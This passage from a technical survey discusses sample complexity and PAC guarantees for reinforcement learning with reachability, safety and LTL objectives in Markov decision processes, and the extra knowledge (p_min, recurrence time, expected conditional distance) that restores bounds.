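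*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an algorithm model-free only if it needs substantially less memory than the full model would take. By this definition the method is model-based, since it may keep one count for every transition probability, or 3,125 counts for 25 states and five actions. A close relative, upper confidence bound value iteration, also re-estimates the transition probabilities from all samples so far, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it as model-based. The name "Q-learning" does not make an algorithm model-free. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that a variant of Q-learning whose memory grows with the square of the number of states is not model-free.

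*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and Allen-Zhu, 2018) analyses a version of Q-learning that does fit the definition. This version also selects actions with high upper bounds, but it stores only a few numbers per state, action and step, and it learns from ordinary episodes without a simulator. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows only √H times faster than the best rate possible for a model-based method, where H is the number of steps per episode.

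For a threshold question, storing the counts is worth the memory. Whenever the bounds on V_h tighten, the recursion can average all the old samples again with the new bounds. An ordinary Q-table can't do this, because its entries already include targets computed from older, looser values.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on ten random MDPs with 3 to 40 states, and on nine models of a pair of dice, with 3 to 17 sides per die and up to 1,369 states. They first computed the best probability for each model with the verification tool PRISM. The learner, which was given only the graph, had to decide whether that probability was above or below a threshold. It was tested on one threshold below the probability and one above it, at distances between 0.05 and 0.11. With δ at 5%, every answer was correct in 100 repetitions of each test on the random MDPs and ten of each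 on the dice. These results are no evidence that the gap in the proof is harmless, because Hoeffding's bound is wide and the thresholds were not very close to the true probabilities.

These are the average numbers of iterations for some of the models:

| Model | yes, with deadline | no, with deadline | yes, unlimited | no, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random, 3 states | 209 | 3,529 | 126 | 111 |
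| random, 10 states | 545 | 5,193 | 891 | 80 |
| random, 25 states | 271 | 25,710 | 1,619 | 154,622 |
| random, 40 states | 390 | 30,949 | 2,402 | 12,159 |
| dice, 36 states | 16 | 40 | 191 | 233 |
| dice, 1,369 states | 24 | 155 | 1,995 | 1,469 |

The paper states the task as checking the claim that no policy exceeds p, so a "yes" in the table refutes the claim and a "no" confirms it. When the requirement has a deadline, Wang and colleagues found that refuting the claim was 3 to 100 times faster than confirming it. The iteration counts for refuting and confirming differ by factors of 2 to 7 for the dice and 5 to 95 for the random MDPs. With 25 states and a deadline of ten steps, one iteration can contain 250 samples, so the "no" in the third row may have taken more than six million samples.

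Without a deadline there is no such pattern. A "no" came sooner than a "yes" in the small random MDPs and later in the large ones, while the results varied across the dice models. Part of the reason may be that the rule for extending the horizon does not use the graph. In the dice models, a policy can end up in a state whose only action leads back to it. The rule then adds a step after every iteration, and the horizon grew to several hundred steps.

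### One policy against all policies

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in the deadline case to needing only one good policy to answer "yes" but evidence about all policies to answer "no".

For a single step, the size of this difference has an exact formula. Juneja and Krishnasamy (2018), in *Sample complexity of partition identification using multi-armed bandits*, calculate the smallest expected number of samples with which any method can decide whether some arm exceeds a threshold, if it may err with probability at most δ. The formula uses the relative entropy

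d(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which measures how easily samples from an arm with success probability q reveal that this probability is not p. If the answer is yes, the minimum is ln(1/(2.4δ)) divided by d(q, p) for the arm that is easiest to tell from p among those above it. If the answer is no, the minimum is the sum of such terms over all arms.

With an error of 0.1 and the actions SHORT and LONG, answering "yes" at p = 0.8 requires at least 39 samples, and answering "no" at p = 0.95 requires at least 70. With ten actions as good as SHORT, answering "yes" would still require only 39 samples, but answering "no" would require 691.

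Always trying the action with the highest upper bound is optimal when no action passes, but wastes samples on other actions when one does. This follows from results in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) on the mirror image of this problem, testing whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a second action succeeds with probability 0.85. Its upper bound can stay at 1 until the learner has tried it 82 times, although trying only SHORT could have settled the question.

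Kaufmann and colleagues propose a rule called Murphy sampling. The learner draws a random set of success probabilities that fits the data so far and has at least one probability that passes the threshold, then tries the action with the highest probability in that set. As the permitted error shrinks, the number of samples the rule needs approaches the minimum, whether or not any action actually passes the threshold.

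In an MDP with many steps, showing that no policy meets the threshold doesn't require testing each policy separately, because policies share state-action pairs. With 25 states and five actions, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic memoryless policies but only 125 state-action pairs. Upper bounds for each pair, one for each number of steps left, cover all policies at once.

Longer deadlines widen the difference for another reason. The lower bound for ten steps is at least as high as the one for a single step, so a "yes" can come from a short, simple plan. In the random MDPs with 20 or more states, the search without a deadline found its "yes" at a horizon of one step. A "no" depends on the upper bound, which for ten steps has to include the uncertainty from all ten.

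### Searching without upper bounds

An earlier method shows what a search can still achieve when it has no upper bounds. Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, look for a policy that exceeds the threshold in the following way:

1. Start with a policy that picks every action with equal probability.
2. Simulate a few thousand runs. For each state and action, record what fraction of the runs that used the pair met the requirement.
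3. In each state, shift probability towards the action with the highest fraction, but keep part of the old policy so that no action disappears.
4. After some tens of rounds of steps 2 and 3, make the policy deterministic by always choosing its most likely action.
5. Test this policy statistically. If it exceeds the threshold, stop; otherwise, begin again.

If the search succeeds, the policy itself is the evidence, and only the final test can be wrong. If five or ten attempts fail, the program returns "Probably True" for the claim that no policy exceeds the threshold. The justification is a formula for repeated attempts. If each attempt finds an optimal policy with probability c, then

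ln η / ln(1 − c)

attempts reduce the probability of missing it every time to η. With c = 0.5, seven attempts are enough for η = 0.01. With c = 0.1 it takes 44, and after ten attempts the probability of having missed the policy is still 35%. The user has to supply c, and the search offers no way to measure it.

In some problems c is 0. Henriques and colleagues search only memoryless policies, even though all their requirements have time limits. In the running example with eight steps and a threshold of 0.95, the counting policy is feasible but no memoryless policy is. Their search would fail however many times it was repeated, unless the state also recorded the number of steps left.

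Searches also failed in their own tests. With two robots on a 75 by 75 grid and a threshold of 0.99, only some of the five runs found a feasible policy, although each had ten attempts. In large random MDPs without structure, the best policies found after five hours typically succeeded with probability around 0.2, although more than 0.6 was possible in most cases. An answer of "Probably True" for a threshold of 0.4 would have been wrong there.

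The method scales to large models because it stores information only about the states its runs visit. In a model of 100 processes competing for a shared resource, with about 10³¹ states, it searched for the policy most likely to let two processes use the resource at once. In under two hours it found a policy that does this with probability 0.987, where the maximum is 0.988. Computing bounds for every state, as Wang and colleagues' algorithm does, is infeasible at that size. Delahaye, Legay and Sedwards propose another search through policies, with the same limitation. When it finds no counterexample, it concludes only that the property probably holds, with a confidence that depends on how many policies it has tried.

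## Why the number of samples cannot be bounded in advance

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues stops with probability 1, but it gives no advance bound on the number of samples it needs. Better confidence intervals reduce that number but don't bound it. Such a bound exists for discounted rewards, but two groups of researchers proved in 2021 that no learner can have one for reaching a goal or staying safe over unlimited time if the bound may depend only on what the learner knows at the start.

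### The PAC guarantee

The standard form of such a limit is the PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". A policy is ε-optimal if its probability of meeting the requirement is at most ε below the maximum. Suppose a learner names its current best policy after every step or reset. In the definition that Alur and colleagues use, the learner has a PAC guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

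N = h(|S|, |A|, |φ|, 1/δ, 1/ε)

of these policies fail to be ε-optimal. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |φ| is the size of the specification, and h is one fixed function for all MDPs. The transition probabilities are not on the list because the learner doesn't know them, so the same N has to be large enough for all of them. The definition limits how many bad policies the learner names, but not when it names them.

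For discounted rewards, algorithms with this guarantee exist, and their N grows only polynomially.

### Rare transitions

The difficulty starts with rare transitions. If an action has a particular outcome with probability q, the probability of never seeing that outcome in n tries is (1 − q)^n. To see it at least once with 95% confidence, a learner needs roughly 3/q tries, which is about 3,000 when q = 0.001 and 3 million when q = 0.000001.

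Whether a missed outcome matters depends on how much time it has to occur. In a task of eight steps, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance at each step occurs in fewer than one run in 100,000, so a learner that ignores it loses almost nothing. Discounting has a similar effect. If the gate in the running example opens one time in a million, LONG has a discounted value of about 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, and a learner that believes the gate never opens underestimates this value by only that much. Over unlimited time, LONG reaches the goal with probability 1, but the same learner would estimate that probability as 0.

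### Robustness

Alur and colleagues describe this difference as a property of specifications. Two MDPs are η-close if they have the same states, actions and start, and no transition probability differs by more than η. A specification is robust if, for every MDP and every ε > 0, there is an η > 0 such that any policy that is optimal in an η-close MDP is ε-optimal in the original. If a specification is robust, a learner can plan with estimated probabilities, provided the estimates are good enough. Discounted rewards are robust, but safety and reachability are not.

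Their example for safety has a start state with two actions, here called STAY and GAMBLE. At first, STAY always keeps the process at the start, which is safe, and GAMBLE always leads to an unsafe state. The transition probabilities then change by η, so that STAY leads to the unsafe state with probability η, and GAMBLE leads with probability η to a state that is safe forever.

| Safety probability | always STAY | GAMBLE at once |
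|---|---|---|
| original process | 1 | 0 |
| after a change of η | 0 | η |

The policy that was perfectly safe is now certain to fail eventually, however small η is. The best policy is now GAMBLE, which is certain to fail in the original process.

### The proof for safety

The impossibility proof of Alur and colleagues uses three processes that a learner cannot tell apart within a number of samples fixed in advance. A robot that starts on the first of two platforms illustrates them. The action STAY keeps it there, and MOVE takes it to the second platform, which it can never leave. Each platform either never collapses or collapses with probability q at every step, and a collapse is unsafe. In process 1 only the second platform can collapse, in process 2 only the first can, and in process 0 neither can. In all three, the highest achievable probability of staying safe is 1.

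Suppose some learner had a PAC guarantee for safety, and let ε be below 1/2 and δ = 0.1. The three processes have the same size, so N is the same for all of them.

1. No policy is ε-optimal in both process 1 and process 2. In process 1, an ε-optimal policy must stay on the first platform forever with probability at least 1 − ε, because the second one collapses sooner or later. In process 2, the first platform collapses sooner or later, so the same policy is safe with probability at most ε. An ε-optimal policy would need at least 1 − ε, which is more.
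2. Consider the first K = 2N + 1 policies that the learner names. If at most N of them are bad for process 1, at least N + 1 are good for process 1 and therefore bad for process 2. No sequence of K policies can keep within the limit for both processes.
3. Choose q so small that (1 − q)^K is at least 0.9. In process 1, the learner then sees no collapse in its first K samples with probability at least 0.9, and by its guarantee it keeps within the limit with probability at least 0.9. Both happen together with probability at least 0.8. The same holds in process 2.
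4. A history without a collapse is at least as likely in process 0. So in process 0 the learner keeps within the limit for process 1 with probability at least 0.8, and within the limit for process 2 with probability at least 0.8. By step 2 these two events exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. They add up to at least 1.6, and the supposed learner cannot exist.

The function h fixes N before anyone chooses q. If N were a million, a platform that collapses once in 20 million steps would break the guarantee. According to Alur and colleagues, a modified version of the proof covers reachability. Long-run average rewards have no PAC algorithm either, since they can express safety exactly.

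### No robust translation into rewards

The earlier result that no translation into discounted rewards is robust holds because discounted rewards are robust specifications, while safety and reachability are not. For safety, a robust translation would need, for every ε > 0, an ε′ > 0 such that every ε′-optimal policy for the reward is ε-optimal for safety. Alur and colleagues prove that no step-wise translation, in which each step of the new process uses at most one step of the old, achieves this with a robust reward.

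The proof uses the STAY and GAMBLE example again. A translation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it produces the same reward for the original process and the changed one. The two translated processes are also η-close, because each of their steps only mixes old transitions with fixed weights. A policy that maximises the reward in the translated version of the changed process must choose GAMBLE, the best action for safety in the changed process. For small enough η, the robustness of the reward makes this policy ε′-optimal in the translated version of the original process, and the robustness of the translation then makes it ε-optimal for safety in the original process. This is a contradiction, because GAMBLE has safety probability 0 in the original process.

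The argument that a robust translation would yield a PAC algorithm for safety cannot replace this proof. It requires ε′ to be independent of the transition probabilities, but the definition allows ε′ to depend on them. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a robust translation exists if it may use any number of old steps for each new one.

### Thresholds

When a learner only has to meet a threshold within a fixed number of steps, a wide margin between the best probability and the threshold saves many samples. Over unlimited time, even a wide margin doesn't bound the number of samples, as a variant of the running example shows. The variant replaces SHORT and LONG with two gates, LEFT and RIGHT. At each step the robot tries one gate, which opens with probability q. In one process LEFT leads to the goal and RIGHT to the trap, and in the other the destinations are swapped. *On the (In)Tractability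 of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses this pair of processes.

They prove that any policy's probabilities of reaching the goal in the two processes add up to 1. The processes look identical until a gate opens, so the policy behaves the same way in both. Whichever gate opens leads to the goal in exactly one of them. A policy that succeeds with probability above 0.95 in one process therefore succeeds with probability below 0.05 in the other. For any threshold of at least 1/2, no policy is feasible in both.

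The best probability is 1 in both processes. With a threshold of 0.6 the margin is 0.4, and the learner may even know this. As long as no gate has opened, it can only guess, and in at least one of the processes its guess is infeasible with probability at least 1/2. All N tries fail to open a gate with probability (1 − q)^N. To be wrong with probability at most δ, the learner needs ½(1 − q)^N ≤ δ, which means

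N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − q).

For δ = 0.05, this bound is 22 tries when q = 0.1, about 2,300 when q = 0.001, and about 2.3 million when q = 0.000001. Yang and colleagues derive the same bound for ε-optimal policies, and extending it to thresholds only requires replacing "ε-optimal" with "feasible".

With a threshold below 1/2, tossing a coin between the two gates is feasible in both processes, but with enough gates no policy is feasible in every process. If only one of ten gates leads to the goal, there are ten possible processes. A policy's probabilities of choosing each gate add up to 1, so at a threshold of 0.25 it can be feasible in at most three of them.

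A wide margin also doesn't help decide whether a feasible policy exists, because no finite number of failed tries proves that a gate can never open.

### Which specifications are learnable

The theorem of Alur and colleagues covers simple safety specifications. Yang and colleagues settle the question for every LTL formula, using a slightly different guarantee. Their learner takes N samples and then outputs one policy, which must be ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, and N must be polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε and 1/δ. They prove that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Reach the goal within eight steps" is finitary, but "reach the goal", "stay safe forever" and "visit a marked state infinitely often" are not.

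For every formula that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues find a pattern that a run can repeat forever. Repeating it forever determines whether the run satisfies the formula, but the run can still reverse that result after any finite number of repetitions. For example, a run that has stayed safe can still enter an unsafe state, and a run that would fail by waiting forever can still reach the goal after any finite wait. Yang and colleagues then label the states of the two-gate process so that one gate continues the pattern forever and the other breaks it. A run satisfies the formula only if it goes through the correct gate, so the lower bound on N applies to these formulas too. The bound holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state, so the stronger simulator that Wang and colleagues use does not remove the problem.

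For finitary formulas, they run an automaton alongside the process and give a reward of 1 when it accepts. This is an ordinary task of H steps. An existing algorithm solves it with a number of samples that, apart from constants and logarithms, is at most

(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ).

Here |S| is the number of states in the product with the automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The bound may be huge, but it contains no transition probability.

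### How existing algorithms behave

Yang and colleagues also measured how many samples existing methods need. They combined five reward designs for LTL with three learning algorithms (Q-learning and two of its relatives). The designs were a constant reward, Bozkurt and colleagues' design with two discount factors, and three versions of Hahn and colleagues' jump design. In the two-gate process, they gave q five values from 0.1 down to 0.001 and gave the learners between 10 and 100,000 samples. They repeated each setting until they could estimate precisely how often the result was within 0.1 of optimal.

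For every q, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew, and a smaller q required more samples. The results were similar for the other combinations and on a grid where cells hold the robot in place with probability 0.6 to 0.9 and some trap it forever. A user who has used 10,000 samples cannot tell which curve applies, because q is unknown.

The paper says that the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grows exponentially. But each value of q was about 3.2 times smaller than the one before, and over such steps growth in proportion to 1/q also looks exponential. The theoretical minimum grows this way, from 16 samples at q = 0.1 to 1,609 at q = 0.001.

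### Continuous objectives

Rewards and LTL formulas both assign a number to every run (1 or 0 for a formula). In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) give a sufficient condition for PAC-learnability that applies to both. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is an H such that any two runs with the same first H steps receive values at most ε apart. They prove that every such objective is PAC-learnable by cutting runs off at H and treating the whole history as the state. If a program can also compute the value of a run to any desired precision, the learner's computing time is also bounded.

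With a reward of 1 on first reaching the goal and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, runs that agree for 459 steps have values within 0.01 of each other. Without discounting, two runs can agree for any number of steps H and still differ in value by 1, because one then reaches the goal and the other never does. An objective whose only values are 0 and 1 is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary, so the two theorems agree on such objectives.

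The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that penalises one particular run, which no memoryless policy in a finite MDP can produce with positive probability. The objective is not continuous, but every memoryless policy is optimal, so no learning is needed.

They apply the theorem to the reward with two discount factors below 1, and write that the same approach works for the jump design. This cannot be right for the jump design without further discounting, because a run that eventually takes marked transitions forever scores 1 however many unmarked ones it passes first, while a run that never takes a marked one scores 0. Where the theorem does apply, it bounds the number of samples a learner needs to find a near-optimal policy for the discounted surrogate reward. With γ = 0.99 and a gate that opens one time in a million, that policy is SHORT.

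### Stopping with probability 1

These theorems are compatible with methods that stop or converge with probability 1. For each process, there is a number of samples after which such a method has very probably finished, but no single number works for all processes of the same size.

The learner of Wang and colleagues knows which transitions are possible, so it can identify the correct gate in the two-gate process, where only that gate can lead to the goal. Suppose instead that the correct gate leads to the goal 99 times in 100 and otherwise to the trap, and the wrong gate does the reverse. Both processes then have the same graph, a policy's two probabilities still add up to 1, and the lower bound on N is unchanged for a threshold of 0.95. An algorithm that knows this graph can stop with probability 1, but the number of samples it needs before stopping must grow at least in proportion to 1/q.

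A reliable learner that does not know the graph cannot always stop. Suppose it returns "no" within N tries with probability 0.99 when a single gate never opens. It will almost always return "no" as well when the gate opens with a probability far below 1/N on each try.

Palasamudram and colleagues therefore let their learner run forever. In stage k, it assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 2^(−k), and it aims for an error and a failure probability of 2^(−k) each. With probability 1, every policy it produces from some stage on is optimal. That stage depends on the minimum transition probability and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. Both are 0.1 in the running example, so the guarantee begins at stage 4. With a one-in-a-million gate, it begins at stage 20, and the learner cannot detect when it has reached that stage.

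A learner can find a good policy long before it has evidence that the policy is good. On nine standard benchmarks, the success probability of the learned policy settled at a median of stage 2. On one of them, the lower and upper bounds on the best probability started to converge only around stage 16, although the learner had found an optimal policy long before then.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that Q-learning, which stores no model, converges without a discount factor if no end component contains a state other than the absorbing final ones. Entries for goal states stay at 1, and all others start at 0. The expected time until a run ends determines how quickly errors shrink, as a discount factor otherwise would. In the running example, if LONG is already the better action, an exact update of its entry leaves 90% of the error, and with a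 one-in-a-million gate it leaves 99.9999%. The user doesn't have to supply any probability, but the speed of convergence still depends on one. The algorithm stops when no entry changes by more than a set amount during an episode. Because the step sizes shrink, this eventually happens whether or not the entries are accurate, so the theorem describes only what would happen if the learner kept going.

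Chang and Bansal consider convergence in the limit close to the best possible result. Bounding the number of samples requires further information about the MDP, but not necessarily much. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) restores the PAC guarantee with one additional parameter.

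## What extra knowledge restores a guarantee

The impossibility proofs all rely on a transition so rare that the learner very probably misses it. A user who knows that no transition is that rare, or who doesn't care about goals that take that long to reach, can again bound the number of samples needed. The methods differ in what the user must supply and in how much harm a wrong value does.

### A lower bound on the transition probabilities

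Suppose the user knows a positive lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) treats this as a fairly light assumption. Chemists, for example, typically know bounds on reaction rates, and a program can infer p_min from a model written for the verification tool PRISM without building the model's states.

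If p_min is known, a long enough deadline can replace unlimited time. When a memoryless deterministic policy controls an MDP with |S| states, every state has a path of fewer than |S| steps into a region that the run will never leave. This path has probability at least p_min^|S|, so after |S| · ln(1/ε) / p_min^|S| steps, a run has entered such a region with probability at least 1 − ε. In the running example, p_min is 0.1, and for ε = 0.05 the formula gives about 9,000 steps, although LONG needs only 29. With ten states instead of three, it gives 300 billion. A practical method has to detect when it can stop much sooner, as bounded value iteration does.

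### Lower and upper values from samples

Bounded value iteration keeps a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound U(s) on the value of every state. L starts at 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and U starts at 1 everywhere. If the transition probabilities are known, the algorithm applies the Bellman equation to both bounds until they are close at the start state.

A learner has only counts. Let #(s, a) be the number of times it has tried a in s, and #(s, a, s′) the number of times this led to s′. Ashok and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to turn the counts into a cautious estimate of each probability:

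T̂(s, a, s′) = max{0, #(s, a, s′)/#(s, a) − c}, with c = √(ln(1/δ_T) / (2 · #(s, a))).

Here δ_T is the permitted error for a single transition. The estimates for one action add up to less than 1, so some probability stays unassigned. The lower value counts it as failure and the upper value counts it as success:

L(s, a) = Σ T̂(s, a, s′) · L(s′)

U(s, a) = Σ T̂(s, a, s′) · U(s′) + (1 − Σ T̂(s, a, s′))

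Suppose the learner has tried SHORT 500 times, with 450 successes and 50 falls into the trap, and δ_T is 0.1. Then c is 0.048, so the estimates are 0.852 for the goal and 0.052 for the trap, leaving 0.096 unassigned. If the trap is already known to have value 0, SHORT's success probability lies between 0.852 and 0.948, which rules SHORT out for a threshold of 0.95.

The estimates hold for all transitions at once, apart from the permitted error, so a policy that attains the lower value in the estimated model does at least as well in the real process. The intervals of Wang and colleagues didn't guarantee this.

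Treating unassigned probability as failure lowers L(start) under LONG, because some probability is left unassigned on every try. After many updates, L(start) approaches (0.1 − c)/(0.1 + c), which exceeds 0.95 only once c is below 0.0026. That takes about 350,000 samples at δ_T = 0.01.

Ashok and colleagues also consider a learner that is given the number of different next states each action has. Once it has seen both outcomes of LONG, it can infer that the unassigned probability belongs to the goal or the start, and multiply this probability by the smaller of their lower values instead of by 0. In the worst case the robot is back at the start and tries again, so L(start) approaches 1 as soon as T̂ for the goal is positive, which takes 231 samples.

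### Finding and removing end components

In the two-room example, the upper values of both rooms stay at 1 because each is updated from the other. Brázdil and colleagues fix this by collapsing the end component into a single state. They keep all the actions that can leave the component and replace its internal actions with a single action, "remain", which leads to the goal if the component contains a goal state and to a sink with value 0 otherwise. The merged room then has two actions, the exit with value 0.5 and "remain" with value 0, so its upper value falls to 0.5. Collapsing doesn't change the maximal reachability probability, because a policy can get from any state of the component to any other with probability 1.

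Ashok and colleagues leave the states separate and lower their upper values directly, which they call deflating. Each state in the component gets at most the upper value of the best action that leaves the component, or 0 if no action does.

Both repairs require finding the end components first, and this is where a learner without the graph needs p_min. Suppose an action seems to stay inside a set of states. If it had an exit, the exit would have probability at least p_min, so the probability of missing it n times in a row is at most (1 − p_min)^n. To keep this below δ_T, the learner needs

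n ≥ ln(δ_T) / ln(1 − p_min)

samples. With p_min = 0.01 and an error of 1%, each action needs 459 samples without an exit. With p_min = 0.000001 it needs about 4.6 million. The learner can add up samples from all its simulations, so it doesn't have to go round the loop 459 times in one run.

The learner could use the same test to find out how many outcomes an action has. With p_min = 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, 44 samples are enough to conclude that LONG leads only to the goal or back to the start. Ashok and colleagues use the test only for end components, so their version that isn't given the number of outcomes still needs the 350,000 samples.

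If the user's p_min is too high, the learner can give a wrong answer without warning. Suppose the gate opens one time in a million and the user believes p_min is 0.01. After 459 failed tries, the learner treats the start state with LONG as an end component. Deflating lowers the state's upper value to that of SHORT, and the learner soon reports that no policy reaches the goal with probability above 0.95, although LONG reaches it with probability 1.

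A "yes" answer relies less on p_min than a "no" does, because deflating changes only the upper values. The lower values depend on p_min only because the learner divides its total error among all possible transitions and assumes that each action has at most 1/p_min of them. If the learner uses the number of states as that limit instead, it can prove that a policy is feasible without knowing p_min, and needs p_min only to prove that no policy is feasible.

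### From a theoretical algorithm to a usable one

Brázdil and colleagues published the first PAC algorithm of this kind in 2014. It adapts delayed Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that collects many samples before it changes a value. For each state-action pair, the learner averages the current upper values of the next states over m visits, then lowers the pair's upper value if the average is clearly below it. Similarly, it raises the pair's lower value if the average of the next states' lower values is clearly above it. It stores only a few numbers per state-action pair and no transition counts.

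Every successful change moves an entry by at least a fixed step. An entry can only move between 0 and 1, so the number of changes is limited, and with it the number of occasions on which bad luck can produce a wrong value. In the reworked account that Brázdil and colleagues published in 2025, the step and the delay are

step = ε · p_min^|S| / (6|S|) and m = ln(8ξ/δ) / (2 · step²),

where ξ is the largest possible number of attempted changes. The step has to be this small because news about a distant state may reach the start only through a chain of |S| unlikely transitions. Their p_min also divides each probability by the number of actions available in the state, which makes it 0.05 in the running example. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner would have to try an action about 24 trillion times before changing its entry.

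The 2025 account also corrects the original proof. One lemma stated that the algorithm eventually follows a near-optimal policy, but it may never do so. The lemma's proof also applied a bound for independent events to events that depend on each other. Brázdil and colleagues found similar errors in the earlier paper on delayed Q-learning. The corrected theorem guarantees an interval around the best probability, but Brázdil and colleagues do not explain how to extract a policy.

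Ashok and colleagues made the approach practical by storing counts. In each round, their algorithm runs 10,000 simulations, choosing actions that look best under the current upper values, and then computes new values from scratch for all the states it has seen. The permitted error halves each round, so the errors of all rounds add up to at most δ. The user can stop at any time and receives an interval that contains the best probability with probability at least 1 − δ, though the interval may still be as wide as [0, 1]. Ashok and colleagues prove that some schedule of simulations would guarantee any desired width, but it is far too long to use.

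They tested the program on 16 verification problems, five of them games in which an opponent chooses some of the actions. These are the widths of the interval after 30 minutes for some of the MDPs, with the number of steps that the 2014 method needs before its first update:

| Model | states | width, p_min only | width, number of outcomes also known | steps before first update, 2014 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
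| consensus | 272 | 0.171 | 0.009 | 10^338 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.009 | 0.0006 | 10^1,801 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.059 | 0.00007 | 10^5,998 |
| philosophers | 956 | 1 | 0 | 10^2,068 |
| wlan | 2,954 | 0.867 | 0 | 10^9,947 |
| rabin | 27,766 | 0.026 | 0 | 10^110,097 |

The interval's width fell below 0.1 on 6 of the 16 problems with p_min alone, and on all 16 with the number of outcomes as well. To answer a threshold question, the interval only has to exclude the threshold, so a width of 0.171 can be enough.

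The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality even though the number of samples depends on their outcomes. Kueffner and colleagues found this weakness in many such proofs, and their confidence sequences would fix it.

### The graph, or the time until runs settle

Fu and Topcu (2014) gave another PAC algorithm, which uses the graph of possible transitions. The graph is enough to identify the end components without any statistics, but as the two-gate example showed, it doesn't bound the number of samples. Their algorithm therefore also needs a time scale. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025) describes it as a finite-horizon method whose number of samples grows with the horizon. Ashok and colleagues say it needs the mixing time, which measures how fast the process settles into its long-run behaviour, and must be able to start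 simulations in any state.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) requires knowledge of a time scale, the recurrence time, but not of the graph. The ε-recurrence time of a policy is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some final region twice. Once a run enters a final region, it never leaves and keeps visiting every state there. For LONG and ε = 0.05, T is about 30, because the robot reaches the goal within 29 steps with probability 0.953 and is there again one step later. The recurrence time of an MDP is the largest value over all memoryless deterministic policies.

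The algorithm treats a state-action pair as unknown until it has sampled the pair a set number of times. In its learned model, every unknown pair leads straight to success. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for this model and follows it for T steps from the start. If the policy reaches an unknown pair, the algorithm gains a sample of that pair. If every pair the policy can reach within T steps is known, the algorithm returns the policy, which is within 6ε of optimal with high probability. The algorithm works for every ω-regular requirement, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in |S|, |A|, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

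A polynomial number of samples can still be large. The learner must estimate each transition probability to within ε/(|S|T). In the running example with ε = 0.01, T is 45, so the permitted error is about 0.00007. Guaranteeing this accuracy with Hoeffding's inequality takes more than 300 million samples of each action.

A user who knows only p_min can compute an upper bound on the recurrence time,

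T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the running example with ε = 0.05, it gives about 22,000 steps instead of 30.

### Expected conditional distance

The recurrence time covers all policies, including useless ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) instead uses the expected conditional distance (ECD), which depends only on optimal policies. The ECD of a policy is its expected number of steps to the goal, with runs that never arrive counted as 0. This is the quantity E from the bounds on deadlines and discount factors. The ECD of an MDP is the smallest value among its optimal policies.

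LONG has an ECD of 10 and SHORT has an ECD of 0.9. Despite its name, the ECD isn't an average over successful runs, which would be 1 for SHORT. It also differs from the better-known stochastic shortest path, which counts runs that never arrive as infinitely long and so would be infinite for SHORT.

These parameters can differ enormously on the same process:

| Process | p_min | recurrence time (ε = 0.05) | ECD |
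|---|---|---|---|
| running example | 0.1 | 30 | 10 |
| gate opens one time in a million | 0.000001 | 3 million | 1 million |
| running example with a third action that leads to the trap one time in a million and otherwise stays | 0.000001 | 3 million | 10 |
| twenty heads in a row from a fair coin | 0.5 | 6 million | 2 million |

In the third process, only the ECD is unaffected by an action that no sensible policy would use. In the last process, success takes millions of steps even though p_min is not very small. Svoboda and colleagues prove that the ECD can be as large as 1/p_min^(|S|−1), using a chain like the coin process, where every failure sends the run back to the start.

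They also prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the ECD. In their example, a run takes ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach a state with two actions. One leads to the goal and the other to a trap, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Until it first gets there, it can only guess. With probability at least δ, it names at least

½(1 − 2δ)(ℓ − 2)

policies that aren't near-optimal. For δ = 0.05 and ℓ = 1,000,000, that is about 450,000. Svoboda and colleagues point out that the bound holds even if the learner knows the graph. Their graph shows which states are connected but not by which action, and a graph with labelled actions would give the answer away. As with the two gates, letting each action lead to the other destination one time in a hundred restores the argument.

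The learning algorithm takes a number ℓ from the user and proceeds in two phases:

1. Explore. Starting with the start state, sample every action often enough to estimate its transition probabilities. Then add any state that some policy can reach within 6ℓ/ε steps with probability at least ε/(7|S|), judged by the model learned so far. Stop when there is no such state left.
2. Plan. In the learned model, compute a policy that reaches the goal with the highest probability among those with an ECD of at most ℓ.

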